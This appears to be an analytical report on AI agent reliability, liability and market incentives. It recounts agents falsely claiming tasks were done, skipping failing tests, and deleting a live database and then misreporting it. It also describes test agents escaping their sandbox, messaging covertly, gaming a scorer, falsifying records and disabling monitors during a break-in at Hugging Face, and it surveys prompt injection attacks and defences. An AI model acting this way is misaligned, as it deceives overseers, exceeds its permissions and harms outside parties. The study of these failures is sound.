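- A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so, with her approval, it wiped its own email setup and claimed that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.
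- A researcher asked an agent to keep checking whether a file was up to date. It started two background programs that would run forever, announced that the setup was complete and moved on.
- An agent assured a researcher that it had deleted its record of him. It had removed his name from its files, but the name was still in the conversation it was working from.

The person who asked the agent to delete the email saw only a message saying that the deletion had worked. The owner learned that it hadn't because he could check the mailbox himself. A hotel that asks an agent to erase a former guest's data may have nobody who knows where to check.

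Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often agents fail, and ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent. The agents resisted several attacks, including more than 14 variations of one attempt to override their rules. The cases are good evidence that capable models sometimes falsely report success, but not that they do so often.

Users encounter false reports outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled a task. The search found 6,623 failures, and in about 10% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people rarely post about successes and can't post about false reports they never caught.

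### Whether users notice errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested directly whether people notice an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained an error that the checks didn't catch. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

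Participants readily spotted the errors that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who use agents a lot may get better at giving instructions but not at catching mistakes.

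Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors before learning how their first three programs had performed, and 51% afterward. This improvement gives the self-correction argument some support, but the researchers could provide that feedback because they had planted the errors. A hotel with a faulty invoice checker gets no such feedback. The effect of a visible failure may also wear off quickly. Participants caught half of the silent errors that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

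In the study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 people ran into at least one error while using commercial agents. OpenAI's Operator, which controlled a web browser, generally froze without an error message when it failed, and many users didn't realise that it had failed. Some blamed the website, their security settings or themselves, and customers won't leave a vendor over a failure they blame on something else.

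Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate types of failure. The users generally expected the most serious types, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These are opinions about hypothetical cases, and people may find hidden failures more frightening. If the users are right, customers will complain most about the least serious failures because those are the easiest to notice.

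Reputation may be a poor guide to which agent fails least, because online reviews depend on what customers happen to remember. In the same survey, only about half of participants described a specific failure when asked to recall one without prompting. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a type of failure had no relation to how many recognised it from a description.

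People can also misjudge whether AI helps them at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But people may still misjudge the tools' effect, since these programmers did so when assessing their own work in a field they knew well.

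### Cheaper models under the same name

Model substitution is a simpler test of what buyers can detect. Companies often use a language model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests and get text back. Only the provider knows which model produced the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider can save money by secretly answering with a smaller model or a compressed version of the one the customer ordered.

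*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers tested 24 of the resellers' connections with a method that tries to identify a model from its answers, and 11 failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The identification method can make mistakes, but a gap that large means customers were getting a much worse product, whatever the reason.

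Many of those customers were experts. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that used such resellers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Some researchers may have known the risk and accepted it because they had no alternative. Reputation could do little to discipline these sellers, because the people running 15 of the 17 services did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the services have already closed.

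Better tests exist for some models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that works in three steps:

1. The customer sends 200 requests and runs its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer would be if it came from that model.
2. The test adjusts for settings that an honest provider might have changed, since these affect all the answers together.
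3. It counts the answers that still look out of place. If there are too many, the provider has probably used another model for some requests.

The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also took a few minutes of computing. When a substitute had written 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older methods detected no substitutions in the set-ups where the company compared them. The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

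The customer needs a copy of the advertised model to run the test, so it can't check closed models, which their developers keep private. A provider might also recognise a test and use the advertised model to answer it. These studies show that many customers would have trouble finding out if a big AI company substituted another model, but they don't show that any of these companies does so.

### What careful buyers and evaluators can do

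The hotel's false matches stay hidden only because nobody looks for them. If an employee earning $40 an hour spent 15 minutes rechecking each of 200 invoices, the hotel would pay $2,000 and find about 10 false matches. That is a trivial expense for a hotel chain or a bank. Large buyers can also keep a set of old cases with known answers and run every new version of an agent on them.

Rechecking works much less well for failures that are both hidden and rare. To be confident that false matches happened less than once in 10,000 invoices, the employee would have to recheck about 30,000 invoices and find no false matches, which would cost $300,000.

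A large buyer's tests of an agent may also protect small buyers less than its tests of ordinary software do, because an agent's behaviour depends more on each customer's instructions and data. An agent that passes a bank's tests could still fail at a hotel. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still do worse when a user rephrases a request.

Code is easier to check than most other work. Programmers can rerun thousands of tests at almost no cost, as Sumner's team did with Bun, and can undo a bad change. This probably explains part of the early success of coding agents. But tests catch only errors that somebody thought to test for, and the silent errors in the Python experiment had passed all the checks. Agents can also get around tests. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' data reported that an agent told to fix failing tests had instead marked them to be skipped.

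Better design could make an agent's work easier to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned display of its work. Vendors could also show customers the result directly, such as the mailbox after a deletion.

Independent evaluators are the best hope for buyers who can't run their own tests. Princeton publishes its scores for anyone to use, and outsiders can correct its mistakes. Four readers, for example, found an error in the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a task zero unless all five attempts agreed. When the researchers found that some agents had looked up GAIA's answers online, they blocked the sites. OpenAI and Google donated computing credits for the study, but the results were not very favorable to either company.

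Even good public benchmarks are too small to reveal rare disasters. Princeton's basic test runs each model five times on each of 191 tasks, for a total of 955 attempts. If an agent destroyed data once in 10,000 attempts, the failure would have about a 9% chance of occurring during the test. Vendors' own records cover enough tasks to measure such failures, so an evaluator would need access to those records to tell buyers how common the failures are.

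## Incentives in the AI agent market so far

A vendor may know far more than its customers about how often its agent fails, but it has little reason to act on that knowledge if others bear the losses. Apart from buyers' difficulty in judging reliability, the usual explanations for insecure software are liability disclaimers, harm to outsiders and the rush to reach the market first. All three are present in the market for agents. Companies have nevertheless changed some practices after failures, in a few cases within days.

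### What vendors' contracts promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each cap their liability to a customer at roughly what that customer has recently paid them. The table shows the caps in their 2025 standard terms.

| Customer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Consumer | Fees for the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is more | Fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is more |

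A hotel whose agent destroyed its reservations could therefore normally recover no more than a year's fees, as with much ordinary business software. The hotel might recover less, because the terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Someone with a $20-a-month subscription could recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Both companies make business customers responsible for checking a model's output before they rely on it. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many do.

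Both vendors do accept one large risk. If a copyright owner sues a business customer over the model's output, the vendor will defend the customer and pay the damages, with some exceptions. Microsoft made such a promise in September 2023, when many businesses were worried about these lawsuits, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had followed by the end of the year. So competition can quickly push vendors to accept liability. But customers knew about the copyright risk before buying and could refuse to sign without protection. The 2025 terms contained no similar promise about an agent that deletes files or pays the wrong supplier. The EU's Product Liability Directive will override disclaimers for some losses that individuals suffer, but it won't help a business like the hotel.

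### What insurers will cover

Insurers could create some of the incentives for reliable agents that buyers can't. An insurer that paid for agents' mistakes would want to know which agents make the most, and it could charge their users more. Several large insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's version would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

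An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford to pay one company $400 million or $500 million for an agent's mistake, but not to cover the same mistake at thousands of companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hotels, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an agent's error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and the total won't vary much. If every hotel uses the same model and one bad update would hit them all, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100.

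Some specialists do sell insurance against AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected and the customer faces a legal claim. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard and sells insurance linked to the result. If buyers began to demand such policies, vendors would have a reason to pass the audit. These schemes are too new to have much of a claims record, so the insurers have to guess at the risk.

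### The break-in at Hugging Face

Contracts and most insurance policies deal with losses to customers, but the most serious agent failure so far mainly hurt a company that had not bought the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

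METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined an attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They already had the hidden data but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

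The timeline combines OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
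| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the tests |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later rebuilds the server, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown AI system |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents have been doing |
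| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and ten weeks had passed since the first message. OpenAI had several warnings, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that they accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. When it tried to analyse the attack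 with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. These harms fit the definition of an externality, although flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and some carelessly published passwords made the break-in possible.

OpenAI was harmed too, because its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets. The company therefore had a stronger reason to act than a software maker has when a flaw hurts only its customers' guests.

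OpenAI's response was expensive. By late August it had isolated the model most responsible, paused some training and moved staff to security work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. This addresses the cause more directly, because its investigation found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating.

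The gap in OpenAI's defences is good evidence for the objection from software, because customers were better protected than the outsiders whom the company's tests endangered. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The version it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. The tests also ran without the instructions and surrounding software in ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product, which would have cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a technical reason to remove some safeguards, since testers want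 to learn what a model can do without them, but monitoring a model's reasoning need not interfere with the test.

It is too early to know whether the repairs work. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. California's complaint against OpenAI says the company also reported in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

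### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to look for the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, announced three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation.

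The first search missed a fourth case, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So a leading AI company with complete logs of an agent's actions still overlooked a break-in for about seven months, and found it partly because outsiders had asked to see them.

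Anthropic published a further set of cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal.

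The Business Times reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had no contract to cancel, so complaining publicly was one of their few options.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had already built an automatic filter that blocks an agent when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This should protect other people's websites from the tests, but it doesn't remove the tendency to work around restrictions,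 and many of the agents that customers buy need the internet to be useful.

### Release pace and safety documents

Companies that fear losing to competitors are likely to release products quickly and document their safety later. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with developers. They found that releases were accelerating sharply and agents were becoming more autonomous.

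Safety documentation had not kept up. According to the AI Agent Index, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Of all 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published testing by outsiders. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but an unpublished test is little better than none for buyers, because they can't tell which vendors tested their agents and which didn't.

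The events of summer 2026 put some pressure on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI delayed its Astra model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or paused some training and releases, and that Anthropic reassigned teams, which had to meet security conditions before returning to their usual work. Neither company stopped altogether, and OpenAI was selling a version of Astra by mid-November.

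Still, even a few weeks' pause by the two leading companies is more than the race-to-market explanation predicts. Each may have been able to pause because the other slowed down at about the same time. In the earlier example, a vendor that finds a flaw before release loses much less by delaying if its rivals delay too. The two companies also signed a joint letter on pacing. Companies outside the arrangement could take advantage of it. On 10 August, with OpenAI's training still disrupted, Meta released an open-weight version of its most powerful model.

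### Buyers who hold back

Unreliable agents seem to cost the industry some sales. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* (August 2026) reports that unpredictable behaviour is putting businesses off using agents. An executive at GoDaddy compared a bad experience to a snake bite, after which a customer would never go back. Cyera, a data security company, said a lack of trust had "stalled" adoption.

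This supports step 2 of the self-correction argument, since a lost sale costs the vendor money whatever the contract says. But the evidence is remarks from people who sell remedies for the problem, including both people quoted, and the article gives no figures for lost sales. Buyers may also be reacting to the technology in general. If a hotel avoids all agents because one company's agent escaped, careful vendors lose business along with careless ones, and no vendor gains much by being safer than the rest.

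Much of the money is going to companies that protect customers from agents. Cyera's valuation quadrupled to $12 billion in 18 months, and the share prices of the two biggest security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, roughly doubled during the year. Easterly complained that the cybersecurity industry exists to compensate for badly made software, and a similar industry is now growing around agents. One exception is Scaled Cognition, which raised $100 million to train models with reliability built in. If it takes customers from the big developers, those developers will have a direct reason to copy its approach.

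### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out in public, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored it himself.

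Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days, offered a refund and announced changes to the product. Replit began to separate the test database an agent works on from the live one a business depends on, made it easier to restore an earlier version, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. This is close to how self-correction is supposed to work. The failure was visible, the customer knew whom to blame, and the vendor fixed more than the command that caused the damage. Separating the databases protects against many kinds of mistake, including ones the agent hasn't made yet.

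It is less clear that lost sales were the reason. Thousands of people read Lemkin's complaints as he wrote them. A small hotel with the same problem might have received only the refund. Replit kept growing, and investors valued it at $3 billion in September 2025, two months after the deletion.

Other vendors could have learned from the episode, because the press covered it widely and professional programmers already kept test data separate from live data as standard practice. But in late 2025, a user of Antigravity, a Google coding agent, reported that it had erased an entire drive when he asked it to clear some temporary files.

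### Pressure from officials

Governments reacted to the summer's incidents faster than they usually react to a software breach. CyberScoop reports that in August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported.

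California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that only 27 of those incidents were public. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published.

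The fines could be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits METR's investigation used. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices. Either could matter far more than the fines.

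The suit may also affect what companies reveal. California uses OpenAI's own published findings against it in the complaint, so a rival might conclude it is safer to investigate less and publish nothing. California also attacks secrecy in the complaint, which reduces that temptation but may not remove it. METR's investigators described a similar pressure, writing that the fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI had also set the limits of their inquiry and could remove non-public information from their report. An investigator who needs the company's permission is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to the records.

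### How far the fixes have spread

Changes to testing have spread the furthest. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and within weeks Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic followed OpenAI in bringing in METR. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its tests, and the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer enables internet access by default. These changes cost less than another scandal would, and they removed nothing from the products that customers pay for.

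Fixes to products seem to have spread less than fixes to models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they examined run on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models. When one of those companies trains a model to stop at an impossible task, dozens of products could improve at once. Replit separates databases outside the model, so every other vendor has to decide to build that separation itself.

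The record is also short. By early December 2026, only 17 months had passed since Replit's agent deleted the database, and less than five since the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their changes while journalists, attorneys general and worried customers were paying attention. Microsoft's 2002 reforms began with a costly halt in development, and it took years to see which of them had lasted.

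## Differences between attacks on software and failures of AI agents

Fixing flaws protects better against accidents than against attackers. An attacker looks for whichever flaw is left, so a product may still be easy to break into after its maker has removed 99 flaws out of 100. Accidents happen more or less at random, so a company that fixes the most common ones prevents most of the harm. Many failures of AI agents, such as a double-booked room or a deleted database, involve no attacker. Software may therefore have stayed insecure for a reason that hardly applies to agents, in which case its record is a poor guide to whether agent failures will correct themselves.

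This is probably the best objection to the comparison. The history of medical devices fits it, since regulators who focused on accidents still approved pacemakers whose settings a hacker could change.

### A million rare bugs

In 2001 Anderson used an example to show why attack is easier than defence. Suppose a product as large as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

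Anderson wrote that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, which gives Brian a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Brian's figures are ten times too high. The chance of finding a given bug is:

chance = 1 − e^(−hours / 1 billion)

For 10 million hours this comes to about 1%, so Brian finds about 10,000 bugs and has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. (Anderson's figures would be right for 100 million hours.)

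The correction makes his argument stronger. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian still has less than a 10% chance of knowing about any given one. Brian would need 230 years to have a 90% chance of finding a given bug.

Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy would then need only 100 volunteers. A single fix might also remove a whole class of bugs. If half of them were stack overflows (a kind of memory error), for example, a new compiler could remove those. Or the part of the system that has to be secure might be small enough to search completely, though Anderson doubted that software makers would accept the limits this puts on developers.

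AI could also end the attacker's advantage, which depends on the product being too large for the defender to search. If AI made both men 1,000 times as fast, Paddy, the attacker, would find 1,000 bugs a year, but Brian, the defender, would find all but about 45 of the million. By the end of the year, Paddy would have only about a 4% chance of holding a bug that Brian had missed. This assumes that the maker fixes everything Brian reports, that customers install the fixes and that programmers add no new bugs. The patching troubles of 2026 suggest how hard the first two conditions are to meet.

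### Why accidents respond better to repair

In engineering, reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as testers find and fix its faults. Suppose an agent has 1,011 faults. One spoils one task in 50, ten each spoil one task in 1,000, and the other thousand each spoil one task in a million.

| Faults fixed | Chance that a random task fails | Faults left for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
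| None | 3.1% | 1,011 |
| The most frequent one | 1.1% | 1,010 |
| The 11 most frequent | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Eleven repairs prevent about 97% of the accidents. Someone who can trigger the faults on purpose still has 1,000 to choose from.

Progress is much slower after that, for reasons set out by Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. A fault that spoils a share E of tests has a chance of e^(−Et) of surviving t random tests. Frequent faults soon disappear, and the rarest ones hardly ever cause trouble, so most of the remaining failures come from faults that show up about once in t tests. In a large system these add up to a simple rule:

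failure rate after t tests ≈ k / t

Here k depends on how good the program was at the start and how much of it the tests cover. Cutting the failure rate by nine-tenths takes ten times as much testing in total. The rule fits the bug history of IBM's mainframe software well.

Brady and colleagues also show that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests. A change in how people use the program may set off the many faults that remain. Software that seems very reliable after one tester has worked on it often fails quickly when another tester tries it. This is a problem for the objection, because companies keep giving agents new jobs. A year of handling bookings well is little evidence of how an agent will negotiate with suppliers.

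Companies may also decide that a rare fault isn't worth repairing. Anderson reports in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Waiting for repeated reports may be sensible for crashes, but not for failures that cause catastrophes.

### Prompt injection

Some agent failures do involve attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. For example, a booking request sent to a hotel's agent might contain a hidden line telling the agent to email the guest list to a stranger. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model takes in both instructions and data as text, and developers haven't found an equally reliable way to keep them apart.

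Defences against prompt injection tend to look good until attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests.

Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, however, all 200 attempts failed. The risk from attacks evidently depends heavily on the agent's task, as does the risk of accidents.

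Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous model to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says the new model's largest safety gain as an agent is its resistance to prompt injection. No law required this work, which counts in favour of self-correction. The 3/n rule puts the browser agent's true failure rate below about 2.3%, but only for scenarios like those in the test, and real attackers will look for scenarios that the test didn't cover.

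Later work suggests that neither attackers nor defenders have a settled advantage. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from November, reports that resistance to prompt injection falls as the attacking model gets stronger. In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security nonprofit, calls prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's design. OpenAI has said it may never fully solve the problem.

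Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more examples of attacks left agents easier to hijack, because a larger collection can consist mostly of one attack repeated. A developer could therefore block thousands of attacks but only a few kinds.

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and to use separate software to control what the agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises two such systems. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL blocked all the attacks it was designed to stop, and its agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. These figures come from fixed sets of attacks, which also made the earlier defences look good. But *AutoDojo* (2026) tested adaptive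 attacks on five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed ones, and only Progent remained effective. The test used an older, small model, so the result may not apply to current agents.

An agent using CaMeL fails seven more tasks in every 100 than one without it, which is the kind of tradeoff the economic models describe. Buyers will notice those failures, but most can't tell how well an agent would resist an attack. Published attack success rates could change that if all vendors reported results from the same test.

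### Agents that search for gaps

An agent working towards a goal may find gaps in its instructions without help from an attacker. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why this could matter. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

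Yudkowsky argues that the important part of an attack is optimisation, not the attacker's hostility. An optimising process selects for a particular outcome and so steers the system into states that chance would never reach. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which may find clever and unforeseen ways to achieve their goals.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of the ways around a restriction. An agent that tries one of them by accident gets through 1% of the time. An agent that deliberately tries 100 of them to finish its task gets through about 63% of the time, if each has an independent 1% chance of working. Real attempts resemble one another, so the actual rate would probably be lower, but it would still be far above 1%. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were searching in this way for a means of fooling a scorer, with no human attacker directing them.

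The objection therefore holds for only some agent failures. An agent that misreads a date makes the kind of mistake a tired clerk makes, and fixing the most common misreadings will prevent most of the harm. An agent that marks failing tests to be skipped has found a gap in how its work is checked, and if its developer closes that gap, it may find another. Better models should make fewer mistakes of the first kind. But they are also better at finding gaps, so the second kind could become a larger share of the remaining failures unless developers succeed in training agents to stop when they can't do a task as intended.

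### The dispute over the security mindset

People in AI safety have long argued about whether AI developers should think like security engineers. *The Security Mindset* illustrates that way of thinking with an ant farm that Schneier, its author, once opened with a friend. The box contained a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

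Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks "ordinary paranoia" and thinks it is only the easier half of security. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file of users' passwords, or encrypts it and hides the key. One with the security mindset avoids depending on the file staying secret by storing only a scrambled version of each password, which can confirm the password but can't easily be turned back into it. Similarly, he thinks developers should build an AI system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a person approves, rather than guess how quickly it could improve itself overnight. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he treats this mindset as especially important for a very new kind of system, whose builders can't look up established practice.

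The 2022 LessWrong post *Security Mindset* reaches a similar view, drawing on its author's more than 20 years of work in software security. He spent years looking for ways to stop programmers introducing whole classes of flaw, and found practical ones for only about 80% of the flaws in web applications. He expects alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, to be far harder, because software engineers could study many real examples of a flaw before they understood the right fix, while people might not get the chance to learn from a first AI catastrophe. He also found that support from an organisation's leaders, including the incentives they set, was the best predictor of its rate of security flaws. This is only one practitioner's experience, but it fits the objection's claim about incentives.

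Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the analogy between computer security and AI alignment in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Nobody is trying to defeat a training method while a developer uses it, and the training process won't change to make the method fail, so a method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution. Pope adds that parents don't raise children by trying to prove that nothing could ever corrupt them. Even decent people can be corrupted, but they avoid situations that would make them behave badly, and he thinks developers can train AI systems to do the same.

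Pope concedes that users will attack a model after its release, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He thinks the aim should be to avoid creating such an AI. Yudkowsky agrees but expects this to be much harder than Pope does.

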